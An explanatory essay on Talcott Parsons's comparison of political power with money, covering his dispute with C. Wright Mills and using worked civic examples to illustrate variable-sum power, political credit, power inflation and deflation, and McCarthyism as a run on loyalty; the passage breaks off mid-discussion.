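# Talcott Parsons's comparison of power with money, and the loss of power that no one gains

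## Whether a society's power has a fixed total

Social theorists disagree about whether a society can lose power that nobody gains. One side holds that one party's power always comes at another's expense, so when a government can no longer get its way, its rivals or the citizens who defy it have gained power. The other side holds that people produce power together, much as they produce wealth, so everyone can end up with less of it. When citizens stop paying taxes and ignore the courts, roads may fall apart and contracts may become worthless without any new ruler gaining the power the old one lost.

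Talcott Parsons (1902–1979), an American sociologist who taught at Harvard, gave the most elaborate account of the view that a society's power has no fixed total. In 1963 he argued that power circulates through a society as money circulates through an economy. He held that power rests on confidence, that leaders can create more of it as banks create credit, and that it can collapse as banks do in a panic. The comparison grew out of a dispute over who ran the United States.

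### The quarrel over *The Power Elite*

The quarrel began when another American sociologist, C. Wright Mills, argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that a small circle of men at the top of the large corporations, the federal executive and the military made the decisions that mattered to the whole country. All three institutions had grown and centralized. Two or three hundred giant corporations now dominated an economy once made up of many small firms, and Washington had taken over powers once scattered among the states. The leaders often came from similar backgrounds, moved from one hierarchy to another and increasingly coordinated their choices. Mills cited the atomic bombing of Japan and the decision on Korea as cases in which a few men decided for everybody.

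Mills defined the powerful as "those who are able to realize their will, even if others resist it", which is close to a definition the German sociologist Max Weber had used. Anyone who uses this definition will look for contests, and Mills told the recent history of the elite largely as a contest. He wrote that, of the groups at the top, the military had gained the most power, while professional politicians had lost so much that one could almost speak of a political vacuum.

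Summers recalls in *C. Wright Mills's The Power Elite* that the reviewer Adolf Berle found "an uncomfortable degree of truth" in Mills's book but still called it "an angry cartoon, not a serious picture". Marxists also disliked the book, according to the sociologist G. William Domhoff, because Mills did not start from class struggle.

Parsons (1957), in *The Distribution of Power in American Society*, disputed some of Mills's facts. He noted that Mills had not mentioned Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic presidential candidate in 1952 and 1956. Mills claimed that a "military metaphysic" governed Washington, but Parsons pointed out that John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, had been reluctant to join Britain and France in attacking Egypt. Parsons also thought that Mills exaggerated the lasting harm that Senator Joseph McCarthy's followers had done to the State Department in their hunt for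 Communists.

Parsons's larger objection was to how Mills conceived of power. In passages that Read (2012) quotes in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, Parsons argued that Mills held a "zero-sum" idea, in which power serves only to let one group get what it wants by stopping another group from getting what it wants. Parsons accepted that such conflicts occur, but he compared them to conflicts over the distribution of wealth, which presuppose that somebody has produced some wealth. Power, he wrote, "has to be divided or allocated, but it also has to be produced". By power he meant, at this stage, a society's capacity to mobilize its resources for goals to which it has made, or may make, a public commitment.

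The charge that Mills treated power as a fixed total fits his definition of power better than his account of history. He wrote that in corporations, government and the armed forces "the means of power at the disposal of decision makers have increased enormously", which suggests he did not think the total was fixed. Mills knew that a country with a permanent arms industry and a federal bureaucracy could do things in 1956 that it could not do in 1900. His main concern, as he said, was with the people who commanded those means.

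Even if Parsons's concept of power is the right one, it does not refute what Mills claimed about America. Read makes this point and adds that an irresponsible elite might gain power while the society around it, and most of the people in it, lost some. Neither side had much reason to dwell on this possibility. How much power a society has and who holds it are separate questions, so answering one does not settle the other.

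### Fixed totals and variable totals

According to Read, Parsons apparently brought most of this debate's vocabulary into the study of power. A small town's volunteer fire brigade can illustrate these terms.

Power is *constant-sum*, or *zero-sum*, when its total is fixed, so that one party's gain is another's loss. Suppose a town's fire brigade has one captain. If the members elect Anna over Boris, she gains the authority that he would have had. Power is *variable-sum* when its total can grow or shrink. If the members stop coming when the alarm sounds, the town can no longer put out fires. Anna's orders no longer have any effect, but neither the members at home nor the next town has gained any ability to fight fires.

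*Power over* is the ability to make somebody else do something, as when Anna gets Boris to hold the hose though he would rather drive the engine. *Power to* is the ability to get something done, such as putting out a burning house. Parsons drew a related contrast, according to an encyclopedia entry on *collective and distributive power*. Distributive power is the power some members of a group have over others, and collective power is what the group can get done together.

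Power over others is not always constant-sum, and power to do something is not always variable-sum. Parsons encouraged readers to match these pairs by introducing Mills's zero-sum concept and "power over others" together in his review. Read cites the political scientist David Baldwin for the case in which A becomes better able to get B to do something while B also becomes better able to get A to do something. This can happen when two firms come to depend on each other's parts, or when Anna needs Boris's driving and he needs her to sign off his training. The ability to win next month's election, on the other hand, is a power to do something, and only one candidate can have it.

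A theory in which total power can vary therefore has to cover three outcomes. All parties may gain power, as when the brigade recruits and trains, so that the captain's orders accomplish more and every member belongs to a crew that can handle a larger fire. All may lose power, as when nobody answers the alarm. Or one may gain what another loses, as when Boris takes the captaincy from Anna and nothing else changes. Read considers it a main strength of Parsons's theory that it tries to account for all three, with the fixed total as a special case. He also warns against treating the variable-sum view as optimistic, since in some settings a loss for everyone may be likelier than a gain for everyone.

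The constant-sum view is much older, and some cases support it well. In a war, what helps one army hurts the other. Some goods, such as glory or rank, consist in standing above someone else, so cooperation cannot provide them to everyone. The European economic writers and officials whom historians call mercantilists thought that wealth was also constant-sum, and that a nation grew rich by making its neighbours poor. Read notes that the international relations scholar Robert Gilpin dropped their premise about wealth but kept the one about power. In his view, two states may both grow richer, but one can gain power only if the other loses it. Read, who rejects the constant-sum view, concedes that its adherents have so far given the richer descriptions of political life.

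Part of the disagreement comes from how people define power. The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in one place that power is merely "the excess of the power of one above that of another". By this definition, if two parties have strengths of 7 and 5, the stronger has a power of +2 and the weaker −2, which sum to zero. If both double their strength, to 14 and 10, their powers become +4 and −4. The total is still zero, and would be whatever happened, although together the two can now do twice as much as before. Elsewhere Hobbes defined a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", and on that definition the total can rise or fall.

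Whether power can vanish is an empirical question only if the way we measure power doesn't already decide the answer. A fair test would start from something countable, such as how many taxpayers pay, how many officials carry out an instruction, or how many fires the brigade puts out. If that number falls, one can look for a rival whose orders now achieve more, or for citizens who can now do things the old authority prevented. If the search finds someone who gained as much as the others lost, the constant-sum view is correct for that case. If it finds no one, or someone who gained much less, some power has disappeared without passing to anyone.

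### As much banking as the comparison needs

In 1957 Parsons compared power with wealth. This comparison shows only that a total need not be fixed, since people can grow more wheat. In 1963 he compared power with money and credit, and the amount of money can change without anyone producing or destroying goods.

A banknote has almost no use of its own. In *Money in the modern economy*, a Bank of England introduction, McLeay, Radia and Thomas (2014) describe money as a special kind of IOU that everyone trusts others to accept in exchange for goods and services. Most money consists of bank deposits. A customer with £500 in an account holds the bank's promise to pay her £500 on demand, not particular pounds in a vault. She can spend that promise as money because shops and employers accept transfers of it.

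Textbooks in Parsons's day commonly explained bank lending as a chain of deposits and loans. Savers bring £100 to a bank. The bank keeps, say, £10 in reserve, because few savers will want their money on the same day, and lends out £90. The borrower spends the £90, the seller deposits it at another bank, that bank keeps £9 and lends £81, and so on. The deposits add up to £100 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = £1,000. On this account, each bank passes on what savers have entrusted to it, and the banks as a group multiply the original sum. Parsons's comparison of power with money starts from depositors who trust a bank to put their savings to productive use.

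Central bankers now describe the order of events differently. *Money Creation in the Modern Economy* (2014), a companion article from the Bank of England, explains that banks neither simply lend out savers' deposits nor "multiply up" a stock of central bank money. When a bank lends £10,000, it records the borrower's debt and at the same moment credits her account with that amount. The loan creates this deposit as new money, without reducing any saver's balance. Banks cannot do this without limit, because borrowers spend the money, much of it goes to customers of other banks, and the lender must be able to settle with those banks. The total depends in the end on the central bank, which normally steers it by setting interest rates and can also add money directly by buying assets.

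On both accounts lending increases the amount of money, so the newer one is also consistent with a variable total. The accounts differ on the banker's role. In the older one, the banker is a trustee who redeploys what others have handed over. In the newer one, the banker first makes a promise, which keeps its value only as long as people believe it. Money disappears when loans are repaid. New Banking Consensus quotes the most direct statement of this from *McLeay, M., A. Radia, and R. Thomas (2014)*: "the repayment of bank loans destroys money". The borrower's deposit and debt both shrink. No one receives the missing money and no one is poorer, which is a reason to distinguish money from wealth.

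A run on a bank makes people poorer. Suppose a bank owes its depositors £100 million, payable on demand. It holds £10 million in cash and £95 million in sound loans that borrowers will repay over many years. The bank is solvent, since its assets exceed its debts by £5 million, but it cannot pay all its depositors today. On an ordinary day this hardly matters, because some customers pay in while others withdraw.

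Now a rumour spreads and depositors ask for £25 million. The bank pays out its £10 million in cash and has to raise the other £15 million by selling loans quickly. If buyers will pay only 70 pence for each pound of loans, it must sell about £21.4 million worth and loses about £6.4 million, which is more than its £5 million cushion. Within a day, the fear that the bank would fail has made a sound bank insolvent. This can happen even if every depositor is sensible, because anyone who expects the others to withdraw does best to withdraw first. This is why governments insure deposits and central banks lend to solvent banks in a panic.

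Those who bought the bank's loans cheaply profited at the expense of its owners and slower depositors, so that part of the loss from the run is a constant-sum transfer. But the bank will also make no more loans, and a builder who would have borrowed from it to put up a house may find no other lender. If the house is not built, no one gains from that loss.

Inflation and deflation are changes in what each unit of money will buy. If people spend twice as much money while the supply of goods stays the same, prices roughly double and every pound buys half as much. People who owe fixed sums gain, and their lenders lose. Deflation is a general fall in prices, which can follow when banks fail or stop lending, or when people hold on to their money instead of spending it. Each pound then buys more, which helps those who have cash. But debts become harder to repay, customers put off purchases in the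 hope of lower prices, and firms that cannot sell dismiss their workers. Lenders may collect repayments worth more than they expected, if borrowers can still pay, but nobody gains the goods that the dismissed workers would have made.

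## Parsons's account of power as a medium like money

Parsons set out the comparison in "On the Concept of Political Power", published in the *Proceedings of the American Philosophical Society* in 1963. Seven years earlier, in *Economy and Society*, he and the sociologist Neil Smelser had remarked that other parts of society might have something that does for them what money does for the economy. Giordano (2020), in *La teoría de los medios de intercambio de Talcott Parsons*, follows the idea from that book through several papers. He calls it work in progress because Parsons never gathered it into one book.

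A city tax office can illustrate Parsons's whole theory of power. Suppose a city sends a property-tax bill to each of its 50,000 households. Clara pays her £900 bill, though nobody has come to her door and she will probably never meet anyone from the tax office. Parsons wanted to describe what makes people like her pay.

### What was wrong with the older idea of power

Parsons thought that writers on politics had left the concept of power in a poor state, and he named three problems.

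One problem Parsons saw in earlier accounts of power was vagueness. Since Hobbes, people had used "power" for almost any means of getting one's way. If Clara owes the city money, she might pay because the city offers a discount, because a neighbour talked her into it, or because she fears a fine. If all of these count as power, the word doesn't tell us how any one of them works, and we can't ask how power differs from money or persuasion.

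Parsons also thought that nobody had properly explained how coercion and consent fit together. Some theorists held that power ultimately rests on force, and others that it rests on agreement. The tax office seems to need both. Many households would ignore the bill if it were only a request, but the city could never force 50,000 households to pay one by one. Parsons wanted to explain coercion and consent as parts of a single mechanism rather than as two kinds of power.

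The remaining problem was the assumption that the total amount of power is fixed, which Parsons now attributed to the political scientist Harold Lasswell as well as to Mills.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

Parsons defined power as a "generalized capacity to secure the performance of binding obligations". He also specified who owes these obligations, what justifies them, and what happens when someone refuses.

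The capacity is *generalized* if it works for many orders, on many people, on many occasions. The tax office has it if it can collect from householders it has never dealt with, this year and next, and if the city can rely on the same standing to close a street or condemn an unsafe building. Giordano explains that, for Parsons, this generality depends on a symbol. Clara's bill, a sheet of paper with a letterhead and a date, is such a symbol, because she acts on it without seeing the courts and officials that enforce it.

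The *binding obligations* are what people owe, which may differ from what an official wants. Clara owes the tax because she owns a house in the city. Suppose the clerk who handles her file demands another £50 for himself and threatens to lose her papers. If she pays, he gets what he wanted without using power in Parsons's sense, because she never owed him the money.

According to Parsons, these obligations hold among "units in a system of collective organization". A unit may be a person, a firm or a department, and the organization may be a city, a company or a church. The tax office has no power over a householder in the next city, even if its bill is reasonable. Just as money circulates only within a network of markets, power circulates only within an organization whose members have obligations to it.

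The members must also accept the obligations as legitimate because of "their bearing on collective goals". Clara and her neighbours accept the tax, even if they dislike the current mayor or his spending, because it pays for streets and schools, which they regard as the city's business. Parsons gave the example of a voter on the losing side of an election, who still has a duty to accept the government the majority chose. Antonić, in *У ОДБРАНУ ПАРСОНСОВОГ СХВАТАЊА МОЋИ* ("In Defence of Parsons' Power Conception"), makes this part of the theory central and argues that every exercise of power is rooted in norms.

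Finally, there must be a "presumption of enforcement by negative situational sanctions" against those who refuse. A *negative* sanction is a penalty, and a *situational* one changes a person's circumstances, as a fine or the seizure of a car does, without appealing to her conscience. A "presumption" requires only that Clara and her neighbours expect the city to act against people who don't pay. Parsons added that it makes no difference who does the enforcing, so the tax office can leave that to a court.

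Parsons answered the dispute over coercion and consent with these last two conditions. A tax works only if people expect it to be enforced and accept it as legitimate. Without the expectation of enforcement, the bill is a request for donations, and without legitimacy it is extortion. A working tax usually needs little actual force.

The definition also explains why Parsons refused to count obedience won simply by the threat of superior force as power. Suppose an army occupies the city and soldiers go from house to house collecting £900 at gunpoint. Clara pays as she did before, but she is complying with the soldiers' wishes rather than meeting an obligation. Their success depends on their being at her door, and they have no claim on her once they leave. In Giordano's reading, a ruler who loses legitimacy is like a trader who goes back to bartering with lumps of metal, which may still get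 him what he wants but are no longer money. Parsons acknowledged that most political theorists would call the soldiers powerful, but he kept his definition.

This choice makes it harder to tell whether power can disappear without anyone gaining it. If the army collects exactly as much as the tax office did, the city's power, in Parsons's sense, has collapsed on the day of the invasion, and the army has gained none. Total power has fallen because of how Parsons defined the word, even though the flow of cash has not changed. A loss of legitimacy is therefore not enough to confirm his theory.

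### Four ways to get somebody to act

To distinguish power from related concepts, Parsons classified the ways one party (*ego*) can deliberately try to get another (*alter*) to do something. Either party may be a person or an organization. Ego can try to change alter's situation or only alter's intentions, and in either case can hold out the prospect of something good or bad. These two distinctions give four methods. For each, Parsons named a generalized medium, a symbol that lets people use the method without starting from scratch each time.

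| | Something good for alter | Something bad for alter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ego acts on alter's situation** | Inducement: "Pay by June and we will take £20 off." Medium: money | Coercion: "Pay by June or we will fine you." Medium: power |
| **Ego acts on alter's intentions** | Persuasion: "Repairing the roads now will save you money later." Medium: influence | Activation of commitments: "You believe in paying your share, so you would be wrong not to." Medium: value commitments |

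All four leave alter a choice, and what each side does depends on what the other does. The table therefore excludes unconditional gifts and the extreme case that Parsons called compulsion, in which ego leaves alter nothing to decide. For example, if bailiffs tow Clara's car away and sell it, the city gets its money without her doing anything.

Ego has to deliver on an inducement when the other party complies, but on a threat only when the other party refuses. If the city offers a £20 discount and 48,000 households take it, the city must give up £960,000. If it threatens a fine instead, it owes nothing further to the 48,000 who pay and has to act only against the 2,000 who refuse. At £150 for each pursuit, this costs £300,000, but the cost rises to £1.5 million if 10,000 households refuse. A government that people generally obey can therefore rule at low cost.

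Money is a general means of inducement. Without it, a city would have to find out what each road-mender wanted and offer him that. Similarly, power means the city doesn't have to devise a separate threat for each household.

Influence does the same for persuasion. In a companion paper of 1963, *The Concept of Influence*, Parsons described it as a medium that can convince people without detailed information, because they trust the source. In his example of a city's budget office, an engineer says that a bridge needs replacing. The budget officer cannot check the engineer's calculations, and the engineer cannot judge whether the bridge matters more than a new school. Each has to partly take the other's word, relying on a reputation for competence or good judgement. Parsons thought that this trust rests in the end on solidarity, the sense that the speaker is "one of us".

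Parsons took up the remaining medium in *On the Concept of Value-Commitments* (1968), where he described commitments as moral obligations to keep a set of values intact and to try to put them into practice. The penalty for breaking one is mainly internal, such as guilt or shame. These obligations are also much less specific than a tax bill, which sets out how much Clara must pay and when. Giordano retells Parsons's example of a social scientist whose commitment to rational inquiry requires him to judge a paper by its reasoning but does not settle which journal he should send it to.

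Parsons tied each medium to a part of society. Money belongs to the economy, power to the polity (whatever part of a society organizes action towards shared goals), influence to the community that binds members together, and value commitments to the institutions that preserve its culture. He later added media for personality, the organism and the human condition at large. Giordano cites the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who counted seventy-four media that the theory of society alone would need. Parsons's account of power doesn't depend on the other seventy-three and has to be judged on its own merits, even if so large a number raises the suspicion that he was filling in the boxes of a diagram.

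One criticism of the table does apply to power. Scott (2020), a British sociologist who has tried to rebuild the scheme, thinks that Parsons confused the medium with the form of power that people exercise. Parsons described money as a thing that circulates, but he described power as the control some people have over others, which left it unclear what circulates. Scott would therefore distinguish coercion as the method, authority as its generalized form, and "warranted sanctions" as the symbols that express it. For the tax office, this means separating the office's demand on Clara, its right to make that demand, and whatever passes between them when she pays. These are easy to tell apart with a banknote, but Parsons needed a good deal of argument to separate them for power.

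### Matching power with money

Parsons built his case by matching features of money with features of power, one at a time.

Parsons began with the *utility* of goods, their capacity to satisfy wants. Money itself has almost no utility, but it gives its holder control over things that do. The corresponding value in politics is *effectiveness*, a group's ability to achieve its goals. Power gives a city control over what it needs to act effectively, such as staff, land and the cooperation of its residents, but power is not itself effectiveness. A city that uses its power badly may therefore collect every tax bill and still have streets full of holes.

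The political counterpart of the *confidence* that keeps money acceptable is *legitimation*, people's acceptance that those who give orders have the right to give them. Clara takes a £20 note without asking what the central bank owns, and she pays her tax without asking to see the statute. The two attitudes differ more than the comparison suggests, because confidence in money is mostly a forecast of what other people will do, while legitimation is a judgement about who has a right to give orders. Clara could think the city has every right to tax her and still expect none of her neighbours to pay, or she could think the tax a disgrace and pay because she expects everybody else to.

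*Property* corresponds to *authority*. Property determines who may spend a given sum, and authority determines who may use power and within what limits. Parsons called authority the institutional code that organizes and legitimizes the use of power. It belongs to a position and does not circulate. The director of the tax office can sign an order to seize a car, but when she retires, she loses that authority and her successor gains it. Just as a thief may hold money that is not his property, a swindler who prints convincing tax bills may get Clara to pay him without having any authority over her.

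Authority also binds the people who have it. The director must follow the assessment rules, hear appeals and refund overpayments. A mayor must have won his office by the proper procedure. Parsons needed this point because people subject to authority would have nothing to count on if only they had obligations.

In Parsons's comparison, gold corresponds to physical force. Gold lasts, holds a lot of value in a small space, and is acceptable to nearly anyone, even where no common institutions exist. Force is similar in politics. Strangers who share no laws and no language can still deter each other with it, and it is the surest deterrent when everything else fails. A developed economy and a developed state hold gold and force in reserve, and do not use them for everyday purchases or routine tax collection. When Parsons wrote, the United States still sold gold to foreign governments at $35 an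 ounce, though its citizens made nearly all their payments with banknotes or through bank accounts. He thought that only primitive societies traded wholly in metal or ruled wholly by force. Later critics attacked the comparison with gold in particular.

On Parsons's view, the bailiffs matter a great deal, but a city that has to send them to most houses is already in trouble. He could agree that force underlies power in an emergency and still deny that power is force in disguise, much as a banker in 1963 could keep gold in a vault without believing that a cheque was a kind of gold.

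The last pair is *solvency* and *success*. A firm must in the long run take in enough money to cover what it spends. An organization that uses power must likewise reach its goals often enough to justify the obligations it imposes. If the city taxes people for ten years to build a sewer and does not build one, it has failed by the standard Parsons thought proper to politics.

This pair seems the weakest of the five. Accountants can work out whether a firm is solvent, and they will get the same answer even if they dislike its products. Whether a city has succeeded depends on which goals one counts, and residents may disagree about that more than about anything else. For example, the mayor may regard the new stadium as his great success, while Clara wanted the sewer instead.

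### What a person gets for obeying

A woman who sells her bicycle for a £50 note can spend the note later. If power works like money, a person who obeys should also receive something to use later, but it is hard to see at first what that could be. Clara, for example, does not gain a corresponding amount of authority over the tax office by paying her £900.

Parsons's answer was that she receives an expectation that she can invoke the obligations of others later, because she has met her own obligations to the city. If a builder puts a wall across her garden, she can ask the planning department to stop him. If a customer refuses to pay her, she can go to court, and the judge has a duty to hear her. Giordano explains that when power circulates, people exchange expectations about what each will have to do, and nothing changes hands as a coin does.

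This exchange resembles money in two ways. First, Clara's expectation is general. Her £900 did not purchase any particular ruling or repair, just as the seller of the bicycle does not know what her £50 will buy. Second, Clara does not need to collect from the person she obeyed. She paid the tax office, but the planning inspector comes to look at the wall. Each person involved obeys somebody and can call on somebody else. The inspector can order the builder to stop because the builder also lives under the city's rules and relies on them, for instance when he needs a licence. The inspector carries out the planning director's orders and expects her to back him when the builder complains.

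Giordano lists four freedoms that Parsons thought money gives its holder: she can spend it on anything she can afford, choose among sellers, choose when to buy, and accept or reject the terms. Clara's claim on the city gives her only some of these freedoms. She can decide when to ask for help and with which problem. But she could not reject the terms of her tax bill, she cannot take the paid bill to a rival city with better planning inspectors, and she would have to move house to leave the arrangement.

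She also takes a risk. Just as money may buy less next year, someone who meets an obligation today may later find that the court has a five-year queue or that the inspector never comes. Parsons's account of how leaders create power and how it collapses depends on this gap between what people have given and what they can still claim.

### The differences that Parsons admitted

Parsons thought the most important difference between power and money was that power is hierarchical. Money ranks things by their worth. If Clara has £100 and her neighbour has £50, she has more money than he does but no right to tell him what to do. The tax director, however, ranks above her clerks and has power over them, because her decisions take precedence over theirs and they must accept them. This inequality is part of power itself, so it exists even in an organization where everybody is content.

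He thought that neighbouring parts of society soften this hierarchy. Where politics meets the economy, open competition gives people a more equal chance at resources and positions. Where politics meets the wider community, voting has a similar effect. Clara and the mayor each have one vote in choosing who will have authority over them both until the next election. They are equal only in that choice, so the mayor can still close her street.

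Parsons also conceded that power lacks a linear unit like the pound, which anyone can add, subtract and compare across cases. Power instead has an order of precedence, in which national law overrides a city's rules, the city's rules override the tax director's instructions, and her instructions override a clerk's preferences. Clara can use this order to work out whose decision will stand if two conflict, but not how much stronger one is than the other. The order also doesn't rank officials in separate lines of command, such as the tax director and the head of the fire service, neither of whom can overrule the other. Votes can be added up, but the total only shows who won an office, not how much the winner can get done in it.

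The lack of a unit for power is a bigger problem for Parsons than the hierarchy is. An economist can show that prices rose by 5% by comparing what a basket of goods cost last year with what it costs now. Parsons had no comparable way to measure the power inflation and power deflation he wrote about.

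## How power is created and how it collapses, according to Parsons

Parsons could not measure power, but he thought he could explain how its total rises and falls. He tried to do so in the last third of the 1963 paper, where he argued that one party's gain in power sometimes, but not always, requires a loss for others.

### The routine circular flow

Suppose a city dismisses the director of its tax office and promotes her deputy. He gains the power she loses, and the office collects as much tax as before. Parsons thought Lasswell and Mills had generalized from cases like this, which are common in any hierarchy, to whole societies. He compared the case to budgeting a fixed income, where spending more on one thing means spending less on another.

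A whole political system can work this way too. Parsons described leaders and the public as exchanging power and influence. The public gives leaders political support, chiefly votes, which he counted as power because an election result binds everybody. It also makes demands, which he counted as influence because they can only persuade. Leaders make binding policy decisions, which are power, and offer to take responsibility for the group's affairs, which earns them a following through influence.

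Suppose a mayor wins office with the votes of three districts. One wants a bus route, another a playground and another cheaper parking. She delivers all three and does nothing else. She has then used all the power the votes gave her, so she can give a fourth district a library only by breaking one of her promises. Parsons called this the level of "circular flow", a phrase the economist Joseph Schumpeter had used for an economy that repeats the same round of production every year. At this level, Parsons accepted that the total amount of power is fixed.

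In *Money and Power*, Baldwin quotes the political scientist Karl Deutsch, who worked with Parsons on the comparison and described such an exchange of specific support for specific decisions as the political counterpart of barter. Parsons later wrote that "a complex polity could not operate on a basis of political barter". One reason is that if the river floods the mayor's city, she has no mandate to build flood defences, because no district traded its votes for them.

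### Political banking

Most voters do not make such bargains. Clara, the householder who pays her property tax, may vote for the mayor because she trusts her to run the city, even though she dislikes the mayor's parking policy and can't know what problems will come up over the next four years. Parsons compared this general support to a bank deposit.

A depositor still owns the money she puts in a bank while the bank lends it to somebody else, so the same dollars do "double duty". Similarly, Clara keeps her claim on the mayor and can withdraw her support at the next election. Parsons compared the wait for election day to the wait for a bank to open. Until then, the mayor can use Clara's support for purposes Clara never specified.

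This lets the mayor use the power she already has as she sees fit. To increase the total amount of power, Parsons thought, she must use influence, which in her case comes from the prestige of her office rather than its legal powers. After the flood she argues that the city needs a barrier, that every household should pay £40 a year towards it, and that owners should keep their drains clear. Many residents already feel that something ought to be done. For Parsons, the leader's task is to turn this feeling into an obligation that people accept and that the city may enforce. If she succeeds, the city can raise £2 million a year for flood defence from its 50,000 households and get their drains cleared, which nobody could do before.

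The households have less money and less freedom, but they have not lost power as Parsons defines it, because the freedom to ignore their drains did not let them secure obligations from others. If that freedom counts as power, the total has grown by less, or not at all.

Parsons noticed that power and influence have opposite roles in banking and politics. A bank creating credit depends on power, in the form of a binding contract that lets the borrower keep the money for an agreed period. A mayor creating power depends on influence, because she can persuade people that a new rule is legitimate but cannot order them to think so. Parsons also thought a leader can successfully ask people to accept a new obligation only if they see it as consistent with norms they accept and think the problem calls for a binding decision by the whole group. A rule that every front door must be blue would probably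 fail the second condition.

The barrier may take six years to build. Meanwhile the city has to hire engineers, set up a drains inspectorate and write regulations. Parsons stressed that leaders cannot create this extra capacity just by wanting it, so they need supporters who do not demand results by the next election. He compared the process to investment, which makes the group more effective and the new obligations worthwhile if it succeeds. If it fails, residents have paid for years without getting protection from floods.

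Parsons gave two examples of political banking, though he admitted that such cases were hard to pin down exactly. One was foreign policy, where public approval does not reliably turn into votes. The other was government support for research and training, since scholars cannot deliver large blocks of votes. In both examples leaders act without a specific bargain, but neither shows that the total amount of power increased. A president who uses up public trust on foreign aid may have less left for reforming schools. To tell whether power was created or transferred, one would have to know what else the president could no longer get done, and Parsons made no such comparison.

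The comparison with banking is also imperfect because a depositor can empty her account on any working day, while a voter can remove a mayor only if enough other voters agree. Baldwin finds political banking perhaps the most provocative part of the analogy, but adds that the support leaders lend out, like a bank's loans, must return to the system as new deposits. The newer account of banking, in which a loan creates a deposit, may suit Parsons better than the one he used, because a mayor announces an obligation first and it becomes power only if residents accept it.

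### Why a sound system cannot meet every claim at once

Parsons argued that a power system that relies on credit is always "insolvent" by one standard, because its leaders could not fulfil all their commitments at once, even though the claims on them are valid. Bankers would call this illiquidity. A city may be reaching its goals, which was Parsons's test of political solvency, and still be unable to honour every claim immediately.

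Suppose the city's buildings department orders landlords to repair dangerous staircases and wiring. It issues 1,000 orders a year, each in response to a tenant's complaint. Its lawyers and contractors can enforce 50 of them by going to court and doing the work at the landlord's expense. In an ordinary year, 970 landlords make the repairs without being forced and 30 refuse. The department enforces those 30 orders, so every tenant gets a repair, and it could have enforced 20 more.

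Even in its best years, the department would have had to turn away 950 of the 1,000 tenants if all of them had insisted that it enforce their orders. To be certain of meeting every claim, it would have had to issue only 50 orders or become twenty times as large. Parsons thought that only a system with a strictly fixed total of power could be fully "liquid" in this sense.

Parsons suspected that people find this harder to accept in politics than in banking, and are quick to call it dishonest. He saw a fine line between responsible leaders, who commit a group to more than it could fulfil immediately, and reckless ones. He compared the reckless ones to wildcat bankers, who in nineteenth-century America issued far more banknotes than they could redeem.

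### Power inflation

After a fatal fire, the mayor promises action and the buildings department issues 2,000 orders with the same staff. If landlords respond as they did before, 3%, or 60, will refuse. The department enforces 50 of those 60 orders and drops the other ten. The tenants get 1,990 repairs, almost twice as many as before. If the city now hires enough staff to deal with 60 refusals, it will have created power in the way Parsons described.

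If the city hires nobody, the ten landlords who got away with refusing tell others, and the next year 600 refuse. The department enforces 50 orders, and only 1,450 repairs get done. A tenant who holds one of these orders could once count on a repair but now has about a 73% chance of getting one. Parsons called this power inflation. Leaders have extended "power-credit" without building the organization to back it, so the obligations are not fully met when people call on them.

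Inflation need not reduce the total number of repairs. The department still secures more than it did with 1,000 orders, much as a government that prints money may for a while be able to buy more. The department does worse than before only if more than 1,050 of the 2,000 landlords refuse. Each order may therefore secure less even while the institution as a whole gets more done, which matters for the question of lost power.

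Inflation can also start without any new orders. Parsons noted that an office may be "worth less" when the organization around it is falling apart. If the department keeps issuing 1,000 orders but budget cuts reduce the number it can enforce from 50 to 20, ten of its 30 refusers will escape, as many as when it first doubled its orders.

### Power deflation

According to Parsons, power inflation begins when leaders ask for more than they can back up. In power deflation, people stop taking leaders' commitments on trust. He thought that even responsible leaders could face a deflationary spiral like a financial panic.

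Suppose a newspaper reports that the buildings department can enforce only 50 orders a year. Landlords decide to wait for a court order before making repairs. Many would obey if they had proof that the city meant to act, but giving a willing landlord that proof takes the department about as much work as compelling an unwilling one, so it can secure only 50 repairs a year.

| Situation | Orders issued | Landlords who refuse or wait for proof | Orders enforced | Repairs made | Share of orders fulfilled |
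| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary year | 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Twice as many orders, same trust | 2,000 | 60 | 50 | 1,990 | 99.5% |
| Inflation | 2,000 | 600 | 50 | 1,450 | 72.5% |
| Deflation | 2,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 50 | 2.5% |

In the last row, the department has the same staff and legal backing as in the second, but it secures 1,940 fewer repairs. Landlords have kept the money the repairs would have cost, so they have gained part of what the tenants lost. But no landlord, rival official or tenants' union has gained the ability to order those repairs, so that ability has disappeared.

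Each landlord's choice depends on what he expects the others to do. If 30 refuse, the department will pursue all of them. If 600 refuse, each has a one in twelve chance of being pursued, and if all 2,000 refuse, the chance is one in forty. Refusing can therefore be sensible solely because others are refusing. Economists later built formal models of bank runs on this mechanism.

Monetary deflation benefits people who hold cash. In the buildings department, the nearest equivalent of cash is a court order with a contractor ready to act on it. Landlords now respond only to such orders, so the officials who control the department's 50 enforcement slots matter much more to tenants and the mayor than they used to. Some people may therefore gain influence within an institution while it loses most of its power.

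### McCarthyism as a run on loyalty

Parsons examined only one historical case of deflation in detail, the campaign against supposed Communists in American public life named after Senator Joseph McCarthy of Wisconsin. McCarthy became famous in February 1950, when he claimed to know of Communists working in the State Department.

Parsons traced the trouble to the rapid growth of American commitments abroad. Within a few years of 1945, the United States had taken on the largest share of responsibility for resisting Communist expansion. The Communist victory in China in 1949 and the start of the Korean War in 1950 made the burdens of this role visible to Americans.

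Parsons argued that a government always has large unused claims on its citizens' loyalty and sacrifice, which people expect it to call on only in an emergency. In ordinary times an American could be loyal to the nation and also to a church, a union, a university or a brother with radical opinions. As Parsons saw it, McCarthy demanded that almost anyone in a responsible position openly renounce every loyalty that might compete with loyalty to the nation, including family ties, which Parsons called a demand to "liquidate" them. Like depositors who all want cash on the same day, McCarthy was asking for something that people could not supply without doing great damage.

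The army was Parsons's most striking example. McCarthy alleged that Communists had infiltrated it, and in 1953 he investigated its Signal Corps laboratories at Fort Monmouth in New Jersey. An army normally trusts its research scientists to be loyal and gets research from them. McCarthy pressed the army's leaders to put the commitments of everyone connected with it, including scientists, into what Parsons called "liquid" form.

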